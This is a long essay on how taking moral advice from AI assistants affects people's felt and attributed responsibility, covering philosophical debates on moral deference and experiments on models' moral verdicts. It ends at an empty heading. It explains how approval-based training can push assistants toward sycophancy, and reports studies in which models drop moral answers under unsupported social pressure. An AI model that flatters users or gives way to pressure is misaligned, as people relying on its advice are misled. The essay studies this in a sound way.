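# Asking AI for moral advice: effects on human responsibility and moral skill

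## What it means to take moral advice from an AI

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them to draft emails, check facts, and settle moral questions, such as whether they owe someone an apology, whether to lend money to a brother who never pays it back, or whether they were the unreasonable one in last night's argument. The assistants usually answer, and psychologists, economists and philosophers have begun to study how the answers affect people, particularly whether those who act on the advice still treat the decision as their own.

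Suppose an employee notices that a colleague has padded expense claims with taxi rides that never took place and dinners with clients who were not there. The employee likes the colleague and knows that the company dismisses people for this. Unsure what to do, the employee describes the situation to an AI assistant and asks for advice. The assistant gives a verdict, saying that padding expenses is theft and that the employee should report it. The employee files a report the next morning, and the company dismisses the colleague.

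The verdict may well have been correct. Plenty of people would have reported the colleague without asking anyone. The case still raises four questions, which are easy to run together:

1. Did the advice change the employee's judgment, or had the employee already decided?
2. Does the employee feel less responsible for the dismissal than someone who had decided alone?
3. Do other people, the colleague included, blame the employee less once they learn that an AI recommended the report?
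4. Will the employee judge the next such case worse without help? (Philosophers call this kind of loss moral deskilling.)

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. An employee who had already decided to report a colleague can still point to the assistant afterwards and feel less guilty, even though its advice did not change their judgment. Or the answer may completely persuade the employee, who still lies awake worrying about the colleague's mortgage. Deskilling, if it happens, would show up only over months or years, long after people had stopped asking about guilt and blame in this case.

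### Advice and delegation

The employee in this case took advice, because the assistant produced text and the employee read it, made the choice and filed the report. If the assistant had access to the employee's work account, the employee could type "deal with this" and the software would submit the report. That would be delegation, in which the AI system makes the choice or carries out the act itself. Some cases fall in between, such as when the assistant writes the whole accusation and the employee sends it unchanged.

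The distinction matters because some of the most striking findings about lost responsibility come from studies of delegation. A laboratory experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) suggests that people who hand a morally loaded task to a machine shed more guilt than people who hand it to another person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) cite earlier work in which people tempted to lie for money were more dishonest when they handed the decision to an AI system than when they decided for themselves. They cheated more when they could set the machine a goal or pick its training data than when they had to write explicit rules. The proposed explanation is that vague instructions leave room for excuses.

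An adviser leaves less of that room, because the employee has to press the button and knows exactly what it does. But advice offers approval. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* that advice in favor of breaking a rule may let people break it for profit and still see themselves as moral. Advice could therefore lower responsibility in a different way from delegation, and delegation experiments cannot show whether it does. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, a 2026 critique of the chatbot as a product, cites work by Cai and Mattingly as suggesting that handing judgment to a machine can reduce a person's sense of responsibility even when the machine only advises. That may be right, but it needs evidence from people who took advice and then acted themselves.

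### Felt and attributed responsibility

"Less responsible" is also ambiguous. It can refer to felt responsibility, which is how responsible the employee thinks they are, or to attributed responsibility, which is how responsible other people or a court consider them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* borrows a similar distinction from the philosopher Hans Jonas. He separated legal liability for damage and moral accountability through punishment from a person's own sense of responsibility, meaning the habit of considering in advance how one's actions may affect others.

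Even felt responsibility is hard to measure. The same article describes a study of self-driving cars in which respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when operating the vehicle. Yet their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong. Letting a car drive is delegation, so the result does not apply directly to the employee, but it is still a reason not to rely too heavily on a questionnaire item that asks people how responsible they feel.

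People can also feel less responsible for a decision while others hold them more responsible for it. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* discusses the "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for how blame falls on the human user when a system that people regard as autonomous fails. An employee could feel that the assistant was half responsible for a decision while everyone else in the office held the employee fully responsible.

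### Displacement and diffusion

Most researchers who ask why advice would make people feel less responsible start from the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of moral disengagement. According to Bandura, people mostly keep to their own standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't, but this restraint works only when something activates it. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) catalogues the ways people keep it inactive. One is displacement of responsibility, in which a person escapes self-reproach by treating the act as coming from an authority. Bandura's main example is Stanley Milgram's obedience research, in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to punish someone with increasing severity and told them that he took full responsibility for the consequences. People went further when the authority was more legitimate and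 closer to them. Bandura adds that authorities outside the laboratory rarely accept responsibility so openly, and that their subordinates don't become mindless. A good functionary feels a strong duty towards superiors but no accountability for the harm. An employee who says "I only did what the assistant told me" is displacing responsibility in this sense.

Responsibility can diffuse whenever more than one party takes part in a decision, even if none has authority over the others. Bandura lists group decisions, collective action that hides who did what, and the division of labor into subtasks that each look harmless alone. In the expense case, the employee reported, someone in personnel investigated, and a manager signed the letter. The assistant and the firm that built it add to the parties involved, but some of the diffusion would have occurred without any AI. Bandura was writing about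 commanders, officials and committees, so applying his account to an adviser extends it. An assistant cannot give orders or punish disobedience, and unlike Milgram's experimenter, it does not offer to take responsibility for the outcome. *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence*, an article on ethical decisions in organizations, still argues that AI can set off these mechanisms. Diffusion seems the easier case to make, because displacement requires the employee to grant the assistant some authority over right and wrong, and people surely differ in how readily they do that.

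### Two meanings of "moral outsourcing"

The phrase "moral outsourcing" often comes up in this debate, and it has two meanings that blame different parties. In Signal's *human intelligence at the core* (2023), an interview, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury says that she coined it in a TEDx talk. She uses it to describe how companies talk about an AI system as if it were alive and made decisions, which shifts responsibility for its effects from themselves to the machine. She compares AI to a car that hits a wall, where the fault lies with whoever built or drove it. In a later podcast, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Killing Free Will*, she complains of headlines announcing that an AI model erased a company's database, when for almost any other product the headline would be that the product had failed. Bandura had noticed the same use of grammar outside computing, and quotes a driver who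 told the police that the telephone pole was approaching.

The other meaning concerns users and appears in *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics. The post mentions the campaign to "stop killer robots" as newly launched, so it dates from about 2013, several years before Chowdhury's talk. The blogger admits to deliberately outsourcing moral questions about diet, fair trade, the environment and much else to people who have had more time to think them through. The blogger picks people with a broadly similar outlook and occasionally checks their reasoning. The blogger doesn't expect to escape responsibility this way, since ignoring a moral question or taking the default is no escape either. Unlike the companies Chowdhury describes, which are dodging responsibility, the blogger is trying to meet it with limited time.

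Recent writing about AI mostly uses "moral outsourcing" in the user sense, though its scope varies. Hassen (2025), in *The risk of moral outsourcing*, applies the phrase to delegating ethical decisions to AI, which covers far more than asking for advice. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a wider phenomenon, in which people leave it to an AI system to form and maintain their beliefs, which affects their actions and other beliefs. From here on, "moral outsourcing" means adopting an AI's moral judgment instead of forming one's own.

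The conversation alone does not show whether the employee took advice or outsourced the judgment, because they may have typed the same words in either case. They took advice if they compared the answer with what they knew of the colleague and agreed with it, and outsourced if they just copied the conclusion. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of real conversations with AI assistants, deals with this by looking for patterns. Its signs that a user is outsourcing moral judgment include repeatedly asking whether one is a good person, seeking the AI's judgment on ethical questions instead of exploring one's own values, and treating its evaluations as more authoritative than one's own or other people's. By that standard, a single question about expenses is weak evidence either way.

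### Why the assistant gives the answers it gives

The way developers train assistants partly explains the verdict in the expense case. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then commonly refine it using human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model learns to score each answer so that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice. In the usual formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so a lead of one point means that A should win about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the assistant until its answers score well. Raters see only the text and never learn what happened to the colleague, so nothing in this procedure checks whether the advice was good. A firm answer can look more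 helpful to them than "it depends". If the question hints at what the person already wants to do, an answer that endorses it can look kinder and wiser than one that objects. A model trained on enough choices of this sort drifts towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them. The drift is not inevitable, because developers also write guidelines for raters and train on written principles, and a careful rater will mark down a glib verdict. But where approval and good advice differ, this method trains the assistant to win approval.

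### Compared with what?

A claim that AI advice lowers responsibility has to specify what it is lower than. Researchers compare people who consulted an AI with people who got no advice, people who got the same advice from a human, or people who got a different style of answer from an AI. The first comparison measures the whole effect of consulting the assistant, but doesn't show whether any other adviser would have had the same effect. The second isolates the effect of the adviser being an AI rather than a human. The third is the most useful for anyone designing an assistant. For example, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) tested advice with and without reasons and found that the reasons made it no more persuasive.

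A 2025 experiment by Leib and colleagues can support either the claim that following AI advice reduces blame or the claim that people who follow it keep their responsibility, depending on whether the comparison is with no advice or with human advice. Some participants had divided points, worth real money, between themselves and a charity, either alone or after reading advice. A separate group of 633 Americans then judged these choices and could spend up to 20 points of their own to punish each decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. People who chose selfishly without advice drew 5.41 points of punishment on average, while those who did so after an AI recommended it drew 4.33, about a fifth less. But people who chose selfishly on a human's recommendation drew 4.35, almost the same as with AI advice, and the judges held selfish decision-makers more responsible when the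 advice had come from an AI than when it had come from a human.

The human in that comparison was a stranger paid to write a persuasive paragraph. Our employee would more likely have asked a partner or a trusted friend, and the results might have been different with one of them.

The gap is worse for felt responsibility. In a 2023 experiment by Leib and colleagues, people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Those who had read advice then rated who was responsible for their report, from 0 ("I am fully responsible") to 100 (the adviser is). Among people who knew where their advice came from, the average was 28.3 for an AI adviser and 26.9 for a human one, a difference well within chance. On average, then, people kept most of the responsibility with either kind of adviser. The experiment cannot show whether they felt less responsible than people who rolled without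 advice, because the researchers did not ask that group, who had no adviser to share responsibility with.

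## Philosophical arguments about moral deference and responsibility

Philosophers were debating whether adults should take anyone else's word on moral questions well before chatbots could answer them. Moral deference means believing or doing something on a moral matter because someone else says it is right. Its critics mostly object to pure deference, in which a person has every relevant fact and still takes someone else's word for what is right, as the employee might with the assistant. Deference is impure when a person accepts a moral verdict only because the adviser has more of the facts. The employee's deference would be impure if, for example, the assistant had information the employee lacked about how padded claims affect everyone else's budget, and the employee accepted its verdict only for that reason.

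Pure moral deference strikes many people as odd even when the adviser is reliable. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, says that nobody minds if you let a friend calculate the tip, but people expect you to at least try to reason through a moral question yourself. Philosophers disagree about what explains the difference, and some think there is nothing to explain.

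### The case against deferring

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, restates an argument that she first published in 2009:

1. An action has moral worth when someone does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant's shopkeeper, who gives correct change out of self-interest, does the right thing without moral worth.
2. Acting for those reasons takes moral understanding, a grasp of why the action is right.
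3. Understanding is a set of abilities. People develop them by practice and usually cannot pick them up by hearing the answer.
4. So a person who acts on a bare verdict may act rightly, but the action lacks moral worth.

Hills lists six abilities involved in understanding why something is wrong. An employee who understands why padding expenses is wrong can follow someone else's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, conclude from the reason that it is wrong, and give the reason when told that it is wrong. The other two abilities are drawing such conclusions and giving such reasons in similar cases, such as when a colleague rounds up mileage. An employee who knows only that the assistant said to report the padding may not know what to do about the mileage.

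Hills agrees that people can gain moral knowledge from a reliable adviser, so her argument doesn't imply that the employee would be wrong to believe the verdict. She also doesn't object to advice that people examine critically before they accept it. In 2009 she wrote that people have "strong reasons neither to trust moral testimony nor to defer to moral experts". The later paper takes a softer position and compares deferring with drinking. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but some people who try to copy this will fail. Likewise, some people should practice their own moral judgment, and others would do better to find someone reliable and follow instructions. In her view, deferring usually falls short of the ideal but isn't always wrong.

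Taking someone's word on a moral question seems stranger than taking a geographer's word on geography. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, sees this as a puzzle for moral realists, who think that there are moral facts much as there are facts about geography. If there are, some people should be better than others at finding them, and taking those people's word should seem as ordinary as taking a geographer's. In *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), she attributed the strangeness to the difficulty of identifying moral experts, since nobody can check an adviser's moral record without relying on their own moral reasoning. That is an objection to believing the adviser. By 2011 she thought it was only part of the answer, and she added an objection about acting, close to Hills's, that someone who defers cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. In *Skepticism about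 pure moral deference*, she still defends that explanation, now with cases about artificial moral advisers. One of her opponents there, Williamson, dismissed the unease about moral deference in 2025 as a local cultural taste for autonomy.

Another argument against moral deference is that adults should settle moral questions by their own judgment. On this view, someone who adopts another's verdict instead of judging for themselves gives up some autonomy, even if the verdict is true and the action right. Fileva associates this argument with Julia Driver, although Driver put more weight on how hard it is to qualify as a moral expert and on how seriously people take moral norms.

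The autonomy argument is mainly about whether a person's moral beliefs are their own. A soldier who obeys an order he thinks is wrong compromises his autonomy in how he acts, but his moral beliefs remain his own. An employee who makes a report in deference to an AI assistant is in nearly the opposite position, because nobody ordered her to make it, but the belief behind it came from the assistant.

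Fileva objects that someone who defers still chooses whom to trust, which is an indirect form of autonomy. Fileva also objects that people constantly rely on gut feelings they cannot explain, and no one accuses them of judging improperly. This second objection also counts against Hills's view, since a person who says "I can't tell you why, but that's wrong" lacks much of the understanding that Hills asks for.

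### Ordinary reasons to ask

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that there is nothing wrong with moral deference as such. She uses everyday examples. A couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. Because they would save money if it were, they don't trust their own judgment and ask a friend. A girl can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. Someone with a poor ear for tone asks whether an email is rude. All of them have reason to think that the person they ask is less biased or sees such things better, perhaps from practice, as an experienced doctor reads an X-ray better than a novice.

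Hills would reply that people who take advice well weigh it up instead of just accepting it. Sliwa answers that weighing it up can be the wrong thing to do. If self-interest distorted the couple's first judgment, it can also distort their review of the friend's advice, and the longer they think, the easier it becomes to talk themselves out of following it. Sliwa is right that more reflection doesn't always make advice safer, but her argument works only if the friend doesn't share the couple's bias. An AI assistant that has learned to win approval may pick up that bias from the way they phrase the question.

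Sliwa thinks that when moral deference seems bad, something other than the deference is wrong. Sam sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask what he should do. He shouldn't need to ask, but given that he does, he should make the call. Eleanor concludes that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so, but the question is controversial and another sensible friend would have told her the opposite. The owner of a disputed Monet makes the same mistake by believing whichever expert answers the phone, even though the painting's authenticity isn't a moral question.

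Sliwa's third kind of case matters most for AI advisers. Susan asks her mother about every hard moral decision, and when one turns out badly, she says she only did it because her mother told her to. According to Sliwa, Susan is getting someone else to decide so that she can avoid responsibility, rather than seeking advice. An AI assistant would suit Susan even better than her mother does, because it is available at any hour and she wouldn't have to face it afterwards.

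Fileva thinks Sliwa has left herself no acceptable cases of moral deference, because having to ask an easy question reveals a defect in the person, and the answer to a controversial one is unreliable. But many moral questions are neither easy nor controversial. For example, a decent teenager might not know whether particular teasing has become bullying, even though thoughtful people don't split into opposing schools of thought over such questions.

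Sliwa argues that seeking reliable advice because you want to do right itself has moral worth. Sam may deserve less than full credit for his rescue, but his ignorance had already ruled out full credit. Advisers can also explain their verdicts, as a friend does by saying "don't, it would be cruel." In *Moral testimony* (2019), Hills distinguishes transmission, which leaves the learner with second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which leaves them with first-hand knowledge. An assistant could in principle do either, but explanations may not be enough for propagation. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa criticizes Hills's list of abilities for leaving out what people learn from first-hand experience, which no assistant can supply.

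### Deferring to reduce moral risk

In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, Enoch (2014) argues that people have a moral duty, other things being equal, to minimize their risk of acting wrongly. Deferring to someone who is more likely to judge correctly reduces that risk, so he concludes that people sometimes have a duty to defer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the employee judges cases like the expense case correctly 75% of the time and the assistant 90%. Out of 100 cases, the employee acts wrongly in 25 when deciding alone and in 10 when deferring to the assistant. Hills's ideal can then look self-indulgent, because an employee who insists on working out the answers personally makes 15 more mistakes, most of which harm other people.

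Deferring to the assistant changes the employee's decision only when they disagree. If each question has two possible answers and their errors are independent, they disagree in 30 cases out of 100. The assistant is right in 22.5 of these and the employee in 7.5. So even with a much better adviser, an employee who always defers gives up a correct judgment in one of every four disagreements.

The phrase "other things being equal" matters too, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If each of the assistant's mistakes did three times as much harm as one of the employee's, its 10 mistakes would do more harm than the employee's 25.

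Enoch accepts that moral deference seems fishy. In *Moral Deference*, which presents the same argument, he traces this impression to emotion. He argues that people should respond emotionally to what makes an act wrong, such as the money taken or the trust abused, as well as to the fact that it is wrong. Someone who knows only that the act is wrong has little else to respond to. Fileva objects that people can judge a disaster in a distant country to be terrible without feeling much, and nobody finds their judgment suspect.

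In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2014) suggests that perhaps people should almost always defer when they would otherwise seriously risk acting impermissibly, even though it would have been better to reach the same answer unaided. This view seems right, and it keeps the insights of both sides. It also means that Hills and Enoch disagree less than they appear to, since Hills is mostly describing what a virtuous person would do, while Enoch is describing what fallible people owe to those whom their mistakes would hurt.

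### If nobody can check the 90%

Enoch's argument applies only if the adviser is more reliable than the person asking, and no assistant has a certified rate of correct moral verdicts. Suppose the employee thinks the assistant is right either 90% of the time or, because it leans towards whatever answer the question hints at, only 60% of the time. If the employee considers the two equally likely, the assistant's expected accuracy is 75%, the same as the employee's own. Deferring reduces the risk of acting wrongly only if the employee is more than 50% confident in the higher figure.

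Sliwa replies that McGrath's point about checking applies to everyone, since the employee has no independent way to check their own moral judgment either. She is right, but this only puts the employee and the adviser on a par. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes the whole unease about moral deference to roughly this parity, since deferring to someone no better placed than oneself is suspicious.

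Sliwa suggests ways to tell that an adviser is better on a particular question. The adviser may have judged well before, clearly thought about the issue, been recommended by someone you trust, or answered related questions sensibly. The employee could try the last of these on an AI assistant by asking about cases where the answer seems certain. But a model that is good at guessing what the questioner wants to hear would also do well on that test.

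Sycophancy can make the employee overconfident without making them less accurate. If the assistant repeats the employee's own opinion, the employee is still right 75% of the time. But when two independent judges with accuracies of 75% and 90% agree, they are right about 96% of the time. An employee who mistakes the assistant's agreement for an independent judgment will therefore feel about 96% sure while still being wrong in one case out of four.

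### If millions of people ask the same adviser

Suppose a million people face the same question. If they decide alone, about 250,000 of them get it wrong. If they all defer to one assistant that is right 90% of the time, the expected number of mistakes falls to 100,000. But that number is an average over a 90% chance that everyone is right and a 10% chance that everyone is wrong, in which case nobody is left to point out the mistake.

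When everyone defers to the same assistant, the group also loses information. If people's errors are independent, a majority of seven people who are each right 75% of the time is right about 93% of the time, and a majority of eleven nearly 97%. If they all defer to an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time, however large the group. Each person does better by deferring, but the group would do better if they all thought for themselves and pooled their judgments. Real people's moral errors are not independent, because neighbors share newspapers and prejudices, so the advantage is smaller than in this example and could disappear.

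Fileva explains why deference seems wrong in a similar way. She thinks Western societies are committed to what she calls collective moral governance, in which every adult has a duty to help steer the community, much as citizens have a duty to take part in politics. Everyone's arguments and hunches count, whereas people happily leave physics to physicists because they don't think polling everybody would improve it. Fileva sees only a presumption against moral deference, which good reasons can override, and she accepts that high stakes may be one such reason.

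She also admits that some other communities expect believers to defer to a holy book or the young to defer to their elders. She replies that a moral authority may turn out to be selfish, and that even a very wise one cannot take in every perspective. The same worry seems to apply to an AI assistant that answers millions of people's moral questions, though she was not writing about software.

### An adviser that uses the user's own principles

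Giubilini and Savulescu (2018), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose a design that would avoid some of these problems. Users tell the system their moral principles and values, and it collects the relevant facts, applies those principles consistently, and recommends whatever fits them best. The design is based on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is fully informed, disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same answer, but the artificial adviser's answer would depend partly on the user's values. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that the adviser would enhance people's autonomy by helping them live by their own values despite their biases and limited information.

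An employee might enter two principles: don't take what isn't yours, and give people a chance to put things right before you punish them. The adviser might then recommend talking to the colleague privately before reporting them. Another employee with stricter principles would get different advice, so a million users would be less likely to all make the same mistake. Users could also partly check the advice by asking whether it followed from the principles they had entered.

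An adviser that only applies the user's principles may still have to make moral judgments. For example, the principle that people deserve a chance to put things right doesn't settle whether to give that chance to someone who has padded claims every month for three years, so whoever decides is making a moral judgment. Sliwa doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between accepting a moral norm and learning to apply it. If she is right, such an adviser still does a good deal of the user's moral thinking. A cruel user would also get consistently cruel advice unless the designers set limits, and then the principles would no longer be entirely the user's own. Other philosophers prefer an assistant that questions the user as Socrates might, partly because of Shannon Vallor's argument about moral deskilling.

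### Responsibility when a human makes the final choice

If the employee follows the advice and it turns out to be bad, who is responsible? Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually set two conditions for responsibility. Under the control condition, people are responsible only for what was up to them, so a man shoved through a shop window is not to blame for breaking it. Under the knowledge condition, they must have known what they were doing, or at least have been in a position to know, so a nurse who gives the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabeled the bottle has at least a partial excuse.

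In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their makers and operators cannot in principle predict what the machines will do after learning from experience, so it would be unfair to hold these people responsible. The machine is not a sensible target for blame either, so someone may suffer serious harm for which nobody is answerable.

There is hardly any responsibility gap in the expense case, because the employee read the answer, could have ignored it, and knew what a report might lead to. Fileva makes a similar point about a parent who takes a child to a holistic healer instead of a physician. The parent chose to defer to the healer and remains responsible for the child's health.

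However, advice can prevent someone from meeting the knowledge condition. Suppose the assistant wrongly stated that the company only gives warnings for a first offense, and the employee filed the report expecting a warning. Whether this excuses the employee depends on whether they should have checked, and they probably should have, since the staff handbook was a click away. Other false statements would be much harder for an ordinary user to catch. The developer could then say, as Matthias would predict, that it could not have foreseen that particular answer. But a developer that knows its model sometimes invents facts can foresee that kind of error, and it chose to release the model anyway, so any remaining responsibility gap is small.

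Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues (2022) examine advisers of this type in *Blame It on the AI?*. They draw four conditions for moral responsibility from Aristotle and more recent philosophy, turn them into a test, and conclude that artificial moral advisers fail it and so cannot take over any of the user's responsibility. They add that using an adviser well may increase the user's responsibility, because it can inform people about the circumstances in which they are acting. For example, the employee may not have considered that a quiet word might be enough, but can no longer use that as an excuse once the assistant has mentioned it.

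People may not feel responsible even when they are. Fileva quotes a scene from *Henry V* in which the soldier Bates says that if the king's cause is wrong, his men's obedience clears them of the crime. Bates may well be mistaken, but believing this would still make it easier to fight.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, asks what people lose when an AI decides correctly. She is concerned with high-stakes decisions by someone who already has duties to the person affected, such as a judge sentencing a defendant or a doctor choosing a patient's treatment. Everyone is entitled to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect due to a person simply as a person. Susienka argues that recognition respect requires whoever makes such a decision to face what it will do to this particular life and to endorse it anyway, which she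 calls bearing the moral weight. In her view, an AI system cannot do this because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. Handing it the decision therefore wrongs the defendant, even if every expert would have chosen the same sentence. Susienka thinks it also degrades the people who hand over such decisions, because they stop exercising their own moral capacities. Hassen also holds that humans should keep final authority, on the grounds that AI lacks the consciousness needed for moral agency.

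Most of Susienka's argument is about delegation, but part of it applies to advice. For her, a judge who signs off on an AI system's recommendation without making it their own has not borne the weight of the decision. She also doubts that people who are supposed to supervise such systems will often overrule them. Her example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its makers did not intend it to be the sole basis for decisions, but she reports that in practice it often has been. But a judge who studies a recommendation, thinks hard about the defendant and then adopts it would seem to satisfy her. Similarly, the dismissed colleague might care a great deal whether the manager who signed the letter had given them any thought, and much less whether an AI had been involved.

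Susienka wants a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and would let public debate settle which ones. Such a right could lead to more errors. If judges sentenced 25 of every 100 defendants wrongly and an AI system only 10, leaving the decisions to judges alone would mean 15 more wrong sentences. Some of those 15 defendants would surely choose a correct sentence over recognition. A human decision also doesn't guarantee recognition, since a judge with a heavy caseload may not offer much of it.

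Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that it is sometimes better if nobody has to bear responsibility for a tragic choice. In such a choice, moral considerations conflict and every option leaves something important undone, as when a doctor has two dying patients and one ventilator. People can cope by pretending that there was a right answer, by accepting responsibility and living with the guilt, or by passing the choice to someone else, who then bears the burden. Passing it to a machine avoids burdening another person. Danaher claims only that the benefits of doing this sometimes outweigh the disadvantages.

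Danaher is thinking mainly of the doctor, whereas Susienka is thinking of the patient, and both may be right about the same ventilator decision. Danaher's argument is also about delegating the decision. A doctor who only takes advice still has to choose, and escapes that burden only by treating the advice as the decision. Still, if Danaher is right, not every drop in guilt after consulting an AI is a loss. A doctor who feels less guilty after following sound advice in a hopeless case may have lost nothing worth keeping. The employee deciding whether to report a colleague for padded taxi fares has less claim to that relief, because the choice is unpleasant but hardly tragic, and the prospect of guilt is part of what would make the employee check the facts first.

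## Experiments on how AI advice changes moral judgments

Researchers can check whether an AI adviser gives the same answer twice to a moral question, though nobody can certify how often its answers are right. An employee who would get opposite verdicts on different days has less reason to defer to either. If people follow such verdicts anyway, incidental differences in wording may determine their moral judgments.

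### How stable the advice is

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was at fault. A language model rewrote each post in eleven ways while keeping the underlying conflict the same. The researchers then had four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judge who was to blame, and counted how often a rewrite changed the verdict.

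Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or cutting a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than noise, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on about 8% of posts even when they judged the same text three times. Adding lines meant to sway the verdict, such as one saying that everyone the narrator had talked to approved, changed 10.8%. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

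Claiming to be innocent could make the models more likely to blame the narrator. In one post, the narrator had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxiety worse. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him, a result that flattery doesn't explain.

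In a smaller sample, the researchers sent the post alone, with no instructions or list of possible verdicts, which is closer to how people use an assistant. The share of answers blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the answers gave no verdict. These figures are rougher because software had to sort free-form advice into categories. Two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed on only 66% of it, though they agreed on 89% when they only had to decide whether the answer blamed the narrator. Sorting errors alone can't explain such a large drop. An employee who asks for a ruling on a colleague's padded expenses could therefore get different advice from one who just describes what happened.

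Four models designed to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the smaller sample. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones.

Some of this instability may be reasonable. Verdicts that blamed nobody flipped 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed the other party, so the flips were mostly in close calls, where people might waver too. But a user normally sees only one answer, which may not show that a slightly different question would have produced a different one.

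### Pushback, right or wrong

A good adviser should also change its answer when the user raises a sound objection, but not when the objection is bad. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, on factual and moral questions with two possible answers. They then added a line saying, without giving any argument, that experts or most people favored one of the answers.

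On factual questions, the models gave up a wrong answer 40.2% of the time when the line pointed to the right one, and gave up a right answer 31.8% of the time when it pointed to the wrong one, so they had some ability to tell good pressure from bad. On moral questions the two rates were nearly equal, at 36.8% and 37.1%, a pattern Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness.

The moral result may have arisen only because the models' initial answers were unrelated to the answer key. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the key on 50.3% of the moral questions, which is what coin tosses would achieve. If a model's answers are unrelated to the key, the rates at which it changes them under pressure toward the key and away from it should match. The experiment therefore can't show that a model that has reached the better moral answer will abandon it as easily as it accepts a correction.

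It does show that models are suggestible. An unsupported claim about what other people think changed more than a third of the moral answers on average. The share was about one in seven for GPT-4o and almost two in three for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the rates at which they changed right and wrong answers to about 51% each. Telling them to ignore outside opinion cut both rates to about 17%, so it preserved wrong answers as well as right ones. A user who wants to leave the colleague alone could probably get many of these models to agree by mentioning that the rest of the office thinks so.

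### An adviser that rarely hesitates

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how several prominent language models and human participants decided who should get a donated kidney. According to Penn State University's account of the research, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), each choice was between two hypothetical patients who differed in traits such as age, number of dependents, health and drinking habits, and the human answers came from earlier studies with hundreds of participants.

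The models often based their choice on a single trait, such as drinking, where people weighed several. In some versions the researchers offered a coin flip as a third option. People often expressed indecision in these cases, but the models almost never chose the coin flip, even when the patients' claims were close. Additional training on a small number of examples often brought the models closer to people in both whom they chose and how often they were undecided.

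The human participants had no specified medical training, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong. The models' lack of hesitation is more relevant here. Hosseini, who led the study, suggests that people may express indecision because "they don't want to accept agency". If so, a confident adviser gives them a definite choice that they didn't have to make themselves.

### The trolley experiments

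*The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports the best-known experiments on whether people follow moral advice from AI. In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers began by asking it several times, in varying words, whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. It gave arguments sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

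They then recruited 1,851 Americans and showed each one of these answers alongside a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the stranger. Half the participants learned that the answer came from ChatGPT, and the other half read that it came from "a moral advisor".

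The advice changed judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it could reverse the majority view. When ChatGPT had argued for pushing the stranger, 63% of participants approved, compared with 25% when it had argued against it. Participants underestimated how much the advice had influenced them. About 80% said they would have judged the same way without it, but the judgments they said they would have made still differed depending on which advice they had read. They estimated that only 67% of other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

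Those results come from 767 people, or 41% of the sample. The rest failed at least one of two questions at the end about who had advised them and what the advice had been.

#### Advice without arguments

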